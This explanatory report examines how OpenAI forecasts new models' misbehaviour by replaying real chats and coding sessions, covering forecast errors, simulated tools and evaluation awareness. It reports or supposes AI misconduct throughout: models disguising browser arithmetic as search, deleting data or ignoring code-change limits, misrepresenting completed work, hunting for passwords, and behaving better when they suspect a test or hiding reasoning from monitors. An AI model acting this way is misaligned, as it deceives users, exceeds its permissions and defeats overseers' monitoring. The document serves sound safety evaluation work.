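
### Calculator hacking

In a December 2025 post on production evaluations, OpenAI reported that most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour in real use was calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic in the browser and passes it off as a search. OpenAI traced this to a bug in GPT-5.1's training that rewarded superficial use of web tools.

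The audit later found calculator hacking in replayed chats. This is the main evidence that deployment simulation can reveal an unfamiliar problem, but it is a single case, and the team already knew about the behaviour when it ran the test.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the measured rate was 35.2. Chance can't explain the gap, because a sample of 200,000 answers would contain about three cases at the predicted rate and about 70 at the measured rate.

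With an error this large, the team's audit might well have missed calculator hacking if it had first appeared in GPT-5.4. The replay would have contained about three cases, and the team assumed it would take ten to notice a new kind of misbehaviour. In real use, the behaviour occurred once in every 2,800 answers.

The team predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour, and the audit of its real traffic found none. This release was therefore not a test of whether the simulation could have revealed a new kind in advance.

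### Why the largest errors came from the environment

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real one, or because people write different prefixes to the new model. To separate the two, the team waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and replayed it on prefixes from its own traffic. That gives three rates to compare:

- **Forecast:** GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's prefixes.
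- **Own-traffic replay:** GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.4's prefixes.
- **Measured rate:** GPT-5.4's answers in real use.

The first two differ only in the prefixes, so the gap between them is the *prefix error*. The last two use the same kind of traffic, so the gap between them is the *environment error*. As ratios, they multiply to give the total error:

measured / forecast = (measured / own-traffic replay) × (own-traffic replay / forecast).

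Suppose the forecast is 10, the own-traffic replay gives 20 and the measured rate is 30. The environment error is 1.5×, the prefix error is 2× and the total error is 3×. If the measured rate is 12 instead, the replay environment makes the behaviour look too common, which offsets most of the prefix error. The total error is then only 1.2×, so a forecast can look accurate even when the environment and prefix errors are both large.

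With a perfect replay environment, the largest remaining error in the GPT-5.4 study would have been about 2.5×. The 21× error for calculator hacking must therefore include a factor of at least 8 from the environment. So even when replayed on its own traffic, GPT-5.4 can have shown at most about 4 cases per 100,000, compared with 35.2 in real use.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software used in production, which they have since fixed. This is plausible for calculator hacking, because a model is likely to misuse its browser as it does in production only if the replay presents the browser in the same way.

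A developer can work on environment error before release by running the unchanged-policy test on the current model. Prefix error is harder to address because the new model's prefixes don't exist yet, so it is encouraging that the largest errors came from the environment. But all the models in this study belong to one series, and Williams and colleagues warn that the results don't show how well the method would work after a large change in capabilities.

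The rates also vary while the model stays the same. In a typical category, they varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although the largest shifts came with new models. Some of this variation comes from changes that OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions. The rest may come from changing traffic, in which case fresher prefixes should help. The GPT-5.2 prefixes used for the GPT-5.4 forecasts dated from December 11 to January 31, so even the newest was over a month old when GPT-5.4 came out.

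### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI continued to publish simulated rates in its system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecast that graders would flag harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 answers. OpenAI described the method as experimental and warned of "significant biases" in some estimates. It also forecast a rise in fabricated facts but noted that the software for removing personal details from conversations may have caused false positives.

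OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the GPT-5.5 forecasts with real use. By July, it had changed the simulation so much that the comparison would no longer have been fair, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In the card, OpenAI forecast 8.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and found no significant difference in harassment between Sol and GPT-5.5. Most of the fall from 56 to 8.6 therefore probably came from the new way of measuring rather than from the new model.

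For Sol, OpenAI replayed both models on GPT-5.5's traffic and compared the two replays. This cancels any bias that affects both models equally, as in the harassment example above. The card reports four significant changes:

- Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers.
- Disallowed responses about mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%.
- Concealed uncertainty fell by 10%.
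- Misrepresenting completed work fell by about 30%.

OpenAI tested each change at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two of the four could be due to chance.

The card also gives median errors of 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. These come from replaying GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, so they measure environment error alone and don't show how accurate the forecasts for Sol were. OpenAI found that several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

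Sol's simulated answers contained no calculator hacking. The earlier simulation greatly underestimated this behaviour in GPT-5.4, so the result is reassuring only if the new version of the simulation can reproduce calculator hacking that occurs in real use.

One forecast for coding agents has a published outcome. OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own staff and forecast that Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then monitored Sol's use inside the company and found increases similar in size to those forecast. The forecast was useful because it correctly predicted that the new model would be worse. But some of the replayed tasks came from staff who were already using an early version of Sol, so the forecast didn't rely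 only on the old model's traffic.

In September, OpenAI repeated the exercise for its next flagship model and forecast an improvement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which the monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. The card's chapters on safety and alignment contain no forecast for ChatGPT traffic and don't compare the GPT-5.6 forecasts with what happened after that model's release.

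## Which conversations are in the log

A replayed misbehaviour rate is an average over the sampled prefixes, so it is a good forecast only if people's later conversations resemble them. Later conversations may differ because some people's conversations are missing from the log, the way people use AI changes over time, and people may ask a new model for things that nobody asked of the old one.

### The conversations OpenAI left out

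For their ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, which don't appear in a user's history, and conversations with attached files, which their software couldn't yet process. They also excluded traffic from OpenAI's employees, the business version ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build the models into their own products.

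Suppose the log represents 80% of all traffic, and the new model misbehaves there 50 times per 100,000 answers. If the rate in the missing 20% is 200, the overall rate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 80, which is 60% above the forecast of 50. The forecast can also get the direction of a change wrong. If the old model's rates were 60 in the log and 100 elsewhere, its overall rate was 68. The replay would show a fall from 60 to 50 while the overall rate rose from 68 to 80.

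Measuring again after release wouldn't reveal this error, because OpenAI left out the same groups when it checked its forecasts, so the forecast of 50 would look exactly right. We don't know whether the missing groups have higher rates, but they plausibly do for some behaviours. An attached file gives the model one more thing to misreport, and people may choose Temporary Chats for the subjects they least want on record.

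### Correcting the mix with weights

If a group is in the log but too rare, an analyst can give its conversations more weight. This works like inverse propensity weighting, except that the weights compare how common a kind of conversation is in two sets of traffic.

Hicke and Tomlinson found in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) that travel makes up about 0.6% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, but 3.2% among the less active users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. To match that share, each WildChat travel conversation would need a weight of about 5. But a sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations contains only about 600 on travel. If a model answered all 600 without misbehaving, its misbehavior rate on travel could still be as high as 3/600, or 500 per 100,000. That could add 16 per 100,000 to the overall rate estimated for those Copilot users.

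Reweighting the log cannot make up for a group with no logged conversations, such as Enterprise customers. The analyst can only assume that the missing group resembles one that is in the log.

Weighting also assumes that the logged conversations in a category resemble the missing ones in that category. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, tested this on public datasets. Using only users' messages, a classifier was right 78.7% of the time about whether a conversation came from WildChat or from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a site for trying and comparing chatbots. They then selected conversations so that both sets had the same mix of topics, purposes, follow-up requests and lengths. The classifier was still right 74.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

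Some of the remaining differences may be in phrasing and have no effect on misbehaviour, but matching on visible categories still leaves a lot uncorrected. Matching on the classifier's scores worked better. For one pair of datasets, it cut the difference in users' purposes from 13 percentage points to 1.6, close to the 1.3 expected from chance. But this requires a sample of messages from the target traffic, and nobody has one for people who opted out.

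### How use drifts

Hicke and Tomlinson also measured how use of Bing Copilot changed between April and September 2024. The table combines their figures with invented rates of misbehaviour per 100,000 answers for a model that never changes.

| Purpose | Share at the start | Share at the end | Assumed misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 62.4% | 49.2% | 10 |
| Researching a topic | 12.7% | 19.2% | 40 |
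| Writing text | 6.1% | 11.6% | 60 |
| Everything else | 18.8% | 20.0% | 20 |
| **Overall rate** | **18.7** | **23.6** | |

The overall rate rises by about a quarter in six months, although the model's reliability at each task doesn't change. An analyst who knew the later task shares could get the right answer by weighting the older log by them. Before a release, though, the analyst knows only the current mix and has to guess the future one.

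Individual Copilot users barely changed their habits. Most of the drift came from new users, who behaved differently from earlier ones, so a log of established users would have missed it. Reweighting the log could have recovered some of the drift, because the population often moved towards the habits of the most active users, who were already in it.

The misbehaviour rates OpenAI measured often varied more while one model was in use than between successive models, but changes to the *system prompt*, the model's standing instructions, may explain part of this. OpenAI could separate the effect of these changes from that of changing traffic by replaying one model, with a fixed system prompt, on each week's prefixes. Any variation beyond chance would then come from the traffic.

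Chance may also explain much of it. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations from 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice a week, and its measured rate would vary a lot from week to week even if nothing had changed.

Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods, hoping to cover more kinds of conversation and even out seasonal effects. They now think recent prefixes may have been the better choice. Using only recent conversations shouldn't shrink OpenAI's sample, since ChatGPT probably receives far more than 200,000 suitable conversations in a week. But a single week covers fewer kinds of conversation. A week in the summer holidays, for example, contains few questions about exams. The choice is harder for a researcher with a small log, because discarding older conversations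 also makes the estimate noisier.

### What people ask of a new model

Suppose a new model can manage a user's email, and requests to do this become 2% of its traffic. If it misbehaves on 1,000 per 100,000 of these requests and 50 per 100,000 of all others, its overall rate is 0.98 × 50 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 69 per 100,000. Replay forecasts only 50 per 100,000 because the old log contains no email-management requests. Reweighting the logged conversations cannot correct this, since there are none of the missing kind to give more weight.

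People can also return to requests they had given up on when a new model handles them better. If the old model was bad at drafting contracts, the log may contain a few early attempts from people who then stopped asking. An analyst could give those attempts more weight, but would have to guess how many people will try again.

The size of this effect is hard to estimate from earlier releases. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of people who ask chatbots personal questions, found increases over time but couldn't fully separate changes in users' behaviour from changes in the models.

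The most direct remedy is to let a small group use the new model and study what they ask. OpenAI's replay of coding tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol partly did this by including tasks from staff already using an early version. But early users are often employees or enthusiasts, so their requests may differ from everyone else's.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private traffic. To see how well outsiders could forecast without it, Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a dataset of a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting their chats be recorded (*WildChat*, 2024). The conversations took place in 2023 and 2024, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

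GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answered 100,000 WildChat prefixes. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. If the real rate were 50 per 100,000, an error of 2.44× would mean a forecast of about 20 or 122, and 1.75× would mean about 29 or 88. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

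For GPT-5.4, assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same gave an average error of only 1.80×. If a company published the measured rates for its current model, outsiders could therefore probably forecast the next model's rates better from those than from WildChat. But a forecast that assumes no change can't show which behaviours will get worse.

Replaying WildChat can reveal a fault specific to one model, even if the fault is newer than the conversations. Sheahan and Carroll replayed it with five OpenAI models and found that GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat prefixes as in real use. But the forecast errors for the six behaviours most relevant to agents, including calculator hacking, were about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviours. WildChat conversations rarely involve long tasks with tools. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had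 no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

An outside auditor would probably do somewhat worse than OpenAI did with the same conversations. Companies generally don't show outsiders a model's full reasoning, and the WildChat forecasts of misaligned behaviour were somewhat worse when graders couldn't see that reasoning, though perhaps only by chance. OpenAI also ran the models with its full production safety software, whereas an auditor using the API gets answers without everything that surrounds the model in ChatGPT.

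An auditor can therefore use WildChat to look for new faults in ordinary chat, tell common faults from rare ones and compare models on the same prompts. It isn't accurate enough to check a company's claim that some misbehaviour fell by 20%, and it is a poor basis for judging agents.

### Auditing other companies' models

Public prompts allow comparisons between models from companies that can't exchange private logs. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies each answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and an OpenAI model judged the answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented conversations to test for serious misalignment. The two methods gave the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs of those eleven models.

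This is surprising, since one method uses everyday chats and the other tries to provoke dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday chats may reveal something about serious risks, or that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary faults such as false claims. They don't know which explanation is right. They also didn't have the other companies' logs, so they could check WildChat forecasts against real use only for OpenAI's models. WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, so its prefixes may be less typical of what people ask other chatbots.

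Volunteers can also supply their own logs. For *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), 16 people provided sessions recorded with Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, then read replays of those sessions with agents from both companies. Six of the seven Claude Code users expected to rank Claude Opus 5.5 first, but only three did after reading the replays. The study measured preferences, and 16 people are far too few to estimate a misbehaviour rate. An auditor could use the same approach with more volunteers.

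### Newer public logs

Several newer datasets could replace or supplement WildChat, but each has gaps. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses WildChat-4.8M, a larger release that runs to July 2025. Hicke and Tomlinson found that much of the later traffic in that release consists of near-identical prompts for jobs such as translation, apparently sent by software, and that WildChat's users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users.

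*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots shared publicly, the latest from October 2025. People probably share the chats they find impressive or funny, so these may not be typical. The dataset also covers some chatbots much more than others. A filtered version described in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* has 94,086 conversations with ChatGPT but only 911 with Claude. Even if none of 911 answers showed a particular misbehaviour, the upper limit on its rate would be about 330 per 100,000.

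Donated histories avoid this kind of selection because people hand over all their conversations. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses 202,590 conversations, up to February 2026, from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The volunteers came from a crowdworking site, so they don't represent all users in those countries. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right of access under European data protection law to get their histories, then donated them. Researchers can use this route without a company's cooperation.

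For coding agents, *SWE-chat* (2026) provides almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish them. *AgentLogs* (2026) has 635,886 sessions from popular public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, nearly all with GitHub's Copilot agent. Both datasets come from public projects, so neither shows how agents behave in a company's private code. Nobody has yet compared forecasts from these datasets with misbehaviour rates in private traffic, as OpenAI did for WildChat.

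### Privacy and access to better logs

The best data for a forecast is recent private traffic, which companies usually can't share because users expect them to keep it confidential. Removing users' names may not be enough to protect them, since the rest of a conversation can still suggest who wrote it. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) studies this risk using donated chat histories.

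Removing more text makes a log less useful for replay. According to *AgentLogs*, the publishers of TraceLab, another collection of coding sessions, removed the prompts, tool inputs and agents' output, which leaves no conversation to replay. Lighter editing still changes what the new model reads. Suh and Chang found placeholders for removed details, such as dates and links, in about half of ShareChat's conversations.

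A company could instead keep its logs private, run an auditor's graders on them and publish only the resulting rates. Sheahan and Carroll propose that companies test public datasets against their private traffic, as OpenAI did, so that outsiders know how far to trust each dataset.

Another option is to have outside auditors work within the AI company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that will do this: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay in which its staff can read models' full reasoning, some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and transcripts from training and evaluation runs. The published terms don't mention access to users' conversations, which the staff would need to check a deployment simulation. Transluce can ask for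 more access and will report what OpenAI refuses. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public wouldn't see an independent forecast until after a model's release.

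## Simulated tools, missing later turns and signs of a test

Even a log with the right mix of conversations records only what followed the old model's actions. That is enough to replay a chat in which the model answers without tools, because grading requires only the new answer. Replaying an *agent*, a model that uses tools to do things like run commands, edit files or search the web, takes more than the log, because each tool's result influences what the agent does next. Williams and colleagues note that a typical session can involve hundreds of tool calls.

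### When the new model leaves the log

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why a sales report shows the wrong total. The log records how the old model handled the request, and the new model gets the same request in a replay.

| Command | Old model, in the log | New model, in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| First | Runs the tests | Runs the tests |
| Second | Opens the file that calculates the total | Opens the same file |
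| Third | Searches the code for the tax rate | Queries the company's sales database |
| Fourth | Corrects the tax rate | Depends on what the database returns |
| Fifth | Runs the tests again, and they all pass | Unknown |

The log contains results for the new model's first two commands but not for its third. The later records don't help. If the new model also reran the tests, but without correcting the tax rate, some would fail, so the recorded result would be wrong for the new model even though the command is the same.

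If the team running the replay lets the unreleased model query the real database, the model might leak customers' details or delete records, causing the harm that the team wants to forecast. The database has also probably changed since the original session.

### Recorded, rerun and invented results

The simplest safe option is to return the recorded results. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, call this *mock replay* and contrast it with *live replay*, which reruns the original plan on the current systems. In their example, an agent investigates why users can't connect to a database and finds that one of three servers has stopped accepting connections. In a mock replay, a new model receives the same findings, and the team checks whether it reaches the same diagnosis.

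Mock replay uses few resources and can't damage anything, but it tests only how a model interprets evidence, not which evidence it looks for. In the sales example, mock replay would have to return the results of a search for the tax rate in response to a database query. Vispute and Kadam present the method as a proposal and have not yet run most of their planned tests.

They also warn against relying on an agent's account of its actions. One of their agents reported searching the Montreal region, but the command it had sent specified Ashburn. So they record tool calls in separate files that the agent can't edit.

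A second option is to run the new model's commands in a restored copy of the original files, inside a *container*, which isolates them from other systems. This gives correct results even for commands that the old model never ran, as long as they depend only on those files. If the new model's third command had been a different search of the code, it could have been run in the copy. A query to the sales database could not, because the copy doesn't include that database.

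A model may behave differently in a rerun even after its files are restored. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes replaying a few internal environments in which a long-running model had misbehaved, to see whether new safeguards would catch the misbehaviour. OpenAI warns that randomness and imperfect reconstruction might keep the model from taking the same action again. A rerun without misbehaviour is therefore little evidence that a safeguard worked.

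The third option is a *tool simulator*, a language model that invents the result a tool might have returned. Williams and colleagues build on ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues described in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2024). A tool simulator can respond to any command without using a real system, so it could answer the database query with made-up sales figures. Those figures are good enough for a misbehaviour forecast if they lead the agent to behave as the real ones would.

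Mistakes can build up over a long session. If each invented result had an independent 1% chance of contradicting something the agent had already seen or done, a session with 200 such results would have an 87% chance of containing at least one contradiction.

Error messages are especially important, because Williams and colleagues report that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated and real tools from the workplace app Lark, using 25 successful and 25 failed sessions. The team worked out each real tool's starting state and gave the simulated tool the same one. A baseline simulator returned generic error messages where Lark's server gave specific codes. The team's own simulator, which imitates each tool with a program, reproduced the server's format and scored about three times as high as the baseline on two measures of text similarity.

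### Four aids for the simulator

OpenAI combined all three options in a study of about 120,000 coding sessions in which its own staff had used GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 regenerated the last turn of each session, including its tool calls, while a copy of GPT-5.4 acted as the tool simulator. The simulator had four aids:

1. It could read the original session, so it could return the recorded result for an identical command and adapt it for a similar one. This also let it reproduce temporary faults, such as a service that was down that day.
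2. It had the code as it stood at the time, in a container, and could run commands there.
3. It could look up past tool calls and their results from other sessions, to see what a given tool's output normally looks like.
4. It had read-only access to network services, which helped it to work out what a request would have returned.

In the sales example, the first aid covers the new model's first two commands, and the second would cover any search of the code. For the database query, the simulator could look at similar queries from other sessions or read the database itself. If the new model tried to delete a record, the simulator would have to invent the response, because it has only read access.

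To measure realism, Williams and colleagues gave another copy of GPT-5.4 the earlier part of a session and two versions of the last turn, one real and one simulated, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated version 50% of the time. This judge picked it 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four aids. Each aid the team tested seemed to help on its own, and the gains appeared to add up.

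The sample included only sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code. Sessions that relied on files OpenAI couldn't recover are missing, and they may be harder to simulate.

### What the replay forecast for GPT-5.5

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card reports forecasts from a simulator that had the original session and the code. In these forecasts, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, but almost all of the misbehaviour was minor. For example, GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or started making changes when the user had only asked a question.

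The monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions in 0.01% of cases for both models, or about 12 in a sample of 120,000. If GPT-5.5 had 18 such cases and GPT-5.4 had 12, the difference could easily be chance, so a result like this can't rule out a 50% increase in serious misbehaviour.

OpenAI also found no new kind of severe misalignment, but its monitor was much better at recognising the kinds described in its instructions. It caught 97.6% of serious cases in repeated runs on 21 real examples. When the team removed the relevant category from the instructions, the monitor still rated 95% of serious cases as at least moderately severe, but it gave fewer than half of them the serious rating. At the time, people mainly reviewed cases rated serious or higher, so they might have missed a new kind of misalignment.

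### Why fooling a judge is not enough

A judge may be unable to tell simulated sessions from real ones even when their misbehaviour rates are very different. Suppose a model queries a database once in every session. The real database refuses access in 2% of sessions, but the simulated one refuses in only 0.5%. After a refusal, the model searches for somebody else's password half the time, and it never does so otherwise. Its real misbehaviour rate is therefore 1%, but the replay gives 0.25%.

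Even a judge that knew both refusal rates would have to guess when both sessions contained a refusal or neither did. When only one did, the judge should pick that one as real. It would still pick the simulated session about 49% of the time, so the simulator would look almost perfect even though its forecast of the refusal rate was too low by a factor of four. Serious misbehaviour is much rarer than these refusals, so an error in its forecast rate would affect the judge's score even less.

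A score near 50% can also hide errors that offset each other. If the judge chose the simulated version 80% of the time in short sessions and 20% in long ones, with equal numbers of each, the average would be 50%. OpenAI's study also used the same model as simulator and judge, so the judge might miss some of the simulator's errors. The team improved the two sets of instructions in turn over eight rounds, which made the test harder but wouldn't necessarily remove a weakness shared by both.

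In later studies, a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated version for the real one somewhat less often. It did so 42% of the time when OpenAI replayed sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.6% with GPT-6 Astra. The models and sessions had changed too, so we can't attribute the lower rates to the judge alone. A lower rate doesn't prove that the forecast is wrong either, because the judge may detect harmless details, such as an odd timestamp, or a difference in writing style between the old and new models.

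*EnvSimBench* (2026) tests whether a simulator is correct. Each test gives the simulator an environment's state and an action, then compares the output and new state it produces with answers calculated by a program. If an agent deletes a file and then lists the folder, a simulator that still shows the file has made a mistake, even if the list looks natural. The method only works where a program can calculate the correct response, which excludes many of the services agents use at work.

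*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses a judge to score individual tool results and to compare whole sessions. The individual scores can help a team find which results look artificial, but a convincing result can still be wrong.

The unchanged-policy test gives more direct and better evidence than the judge's score. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions and found that the replayed and real rates agreed "just about, within error bars". This is probably a best case, because a model replayed on its own sessions is likely to repeat many of its earlier commands, so the simulator can often use recorded results. A new model will more often run commands that are not in the log, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session is less useful when this happens.

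The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, which later monitoring inside OpenAI supported, was a harder test because it involved a new model.

### When the conversation continues

Like an auction replay with fixed bids, deployment simulation leaves out how people would react, because it stops after one answer. A user might point out a mistake and get a dishonest excuse, or gradually come to depend on a model that always agrees.

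Suppose a new model encourages a user's delusion in 1% of its answers if all its earlier answers in the chat were sound, but in 20% once it has done so. If the old model never encouraged delusions, the prefixes contain only sound answers and the replay gives a rate of 1%. In real chats, the new model's rate would average 1.4% if each chat had five answers and 2.7% if each had 20.

Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. The result is plausible for most of the behaviours they track, because they sample prefixes from every stage of a conversation. The replay therefore already includes late answers, although the earlier answers in each prefix come from the old model.

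But a short extension might miss even a large effect if it builds gradually. In the example, adding a second answer to each replay would raise the average rate only from 1% to 1.1%, well below the real rate of 2.7% in long chats.

One behaviour in the GPT-5.4 forecasts, *emotional reliance*, could plausibly develop over many turns. It means encouraging a harmful dependence on the model. The simulation predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000 answers, but the measured rate was 32.1, about three times as high. We can't conclude that missing turns caused this error. Prefixes from GPT-5.4's own traffic contain its earlier answers and people's replies to them, but the prefix error was at most about 2.5× in any category, so the replay environment must account for at least a factor of 1.2.

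When a model continues another model's conversation, it may imitate the earlier answers, including their faults, or behave differently because those answers don't resemble its own. The prefix error also gives some evidence about this effect, but the limit of 2.5× covers any differences in what users asked as well, and the two could partly cancel. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, so the effect might be larger for models from different companies.

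For agents, gradual effects can occur within a single turn. OpenAI found that its long-running model failed in ways that its usual pre-release tests had missed. Some sequences of actions led to a result that nobody would have approved, although each step looked acceptable. Its models were also worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Replaying a whole turn can reveal such failures if the turn is long enough, but errors in the simulated tool results have the most time to build up in long turns.

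### Can a model play the user?

To continue a chat beyond one answer, a team usually has another model play the user, as Nubank did. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments and users, describes a comparison of 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. Many simulators were too polite and forgiving, which made the tasks easier for the assistant. In another study, assistants performed substantially worse with user models that were trained on real conversations and behaved more like people.

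A forgiving simulated user could hide misbehaviour as well as poor performance. If a model tends to invent excuses when people complain, a simulated user who never complains won't trigger the excuses. OpenAI's finding that extra turns added little could therefore mean either that later turns matter little or that the simulated turns were too unlike real ones.

Simulators may also represent some people better than others. In a study of customer-service tasks described in the survey, the simulators' accuracy varied between demographic groups and dialects. A forecast based on simulators could be reasonable on average but wrong for a group whose members write differently.

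OpenAI uses simulated users in a separate set of tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated user responds to what the model says and tries to draw out a bad answer. These tests can find failures that appear only after a long exchange, but OpenAI deliberately made them difficult and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

Scores from such tests can also be hard to compare over time. On mental health, the GPT-5.5 system card reports a score of 98.1% for acceptable answers from GPT-5.5, but the GPT-5.6 card reports 82.0% for the same model. The two cards report identical scores for the three older models, so either GPT-5.5 or OpenAI's test of it had probably changed.

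### Three measures of evaluation awareness

A forecast can also be wrong because the model recognizes that it is, or may be, in a test and behaves differently. OpenAI notes that this recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Replay should reduce the problem because the prompts come from real users instead of a researcher trying to imitate them.

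Williams and colleagues compared real GPT-5.2 conversations, replays of GPT-5.2 on its own traffic, and six groups of standard evaluations. Two of the groups test alignment, by looking for scheming and for *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score by cheating. The other four test ability in areas such as coding and mathematics. The team used three measures:

- **Evaluation detection** is the share of sessions that a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies as tests after reading them in full.
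- **Verbalised awareness** is the share in which the model's reasoning explicitly considers that its alignment is being tested.
- **Metagaming** is the share in which the model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it.

| Measure | Real traffic | Replays | Alignment tests | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation detection | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% to 100% | 98.89% to 100% |
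| Verbalised awareness | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% to 76.0% | 0.84% to 29.1% |

By all three measures, the replays were much closer to real traffic than the alignment tests were. The detector usually recognised standard evaluations from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms on real traffic mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

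The replays looked slightly less like tests than the real traffic did, and the samples were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Verbalised awareness of being tested appeared in about 21 of 300,000 replays and about 54 of 299,000 real conversations. This may be because the replays contained fewer of the tool errors and other surprises that can make a model suspect a test.

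A second set of monitors checked whether these thoughts affected what the model did, and found an effect more often in the alignment tests than in the replays. This result also favours replay, although a monitor can only infer the effect from the model's reasoning and actions.

### What a low score leaves open

As the detector, GPT-5.2 labelled replays as tests about as often as it did real conversations. It may still have been able to tell the two apart, because its task was to separate tests from real use, not replays from originals. It might have found a replay slightly odd without labelling it a test. The detector also read each session after it had finished, so its labels don't show what the model recognised while answering.

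GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation that an older model started, and it might detect that the earlier answers are unlike its own. These figures come from chats, so they don't show whether an agent would detect invented tool results.

The other two measures miss anything that the model doesn't write down. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 sessions when it thinks they are real, and in 20 when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 40% of replays without saying so, but never in real use, the replays give a forecast of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 cases per 100,000, when the real rate is 100. Removing the sessions in which the model mentions a test wouldn't correct the forecast, because it never mentions one.

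More capable models may recognise replays more often. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models had the same tasks, so the difference comes from the models or from what happened after their actions diverged. The rate was 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models.

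Astra may therefore have received fewer flags for serious misbehaviour partly because it more often suspected a test. To check, OpenAI looked only at tasks on which neither model had mentioned being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol on these tasks, compared with 53% fewer over all tasks. The suspicions that the models mentioned therefore don't explain the improvement, though Astra could still have behaved better because it suspected a test without saying so.

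OpenAI considers the judge's score of 42.6% more informative about evaluation awareness than the comparison with the original sessions, because those sessions came from a mix of models. But the judge was Sol, and Astra might notice signs of a simulation that Sol misses. More reassuringly, OpenAI found almost identical rates of metagaming in real use and in replay, though this measure again depends on what the model writes.

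Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to whether a model suspects a test. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Astra also tends to write less reasoning, and sometimes writes almost none. OpenAI doesn't conclude that Astra is deliberately hiding its thoughts, but a monitor that reads the reasoning can't detect a suspicion the model doesn't write down.

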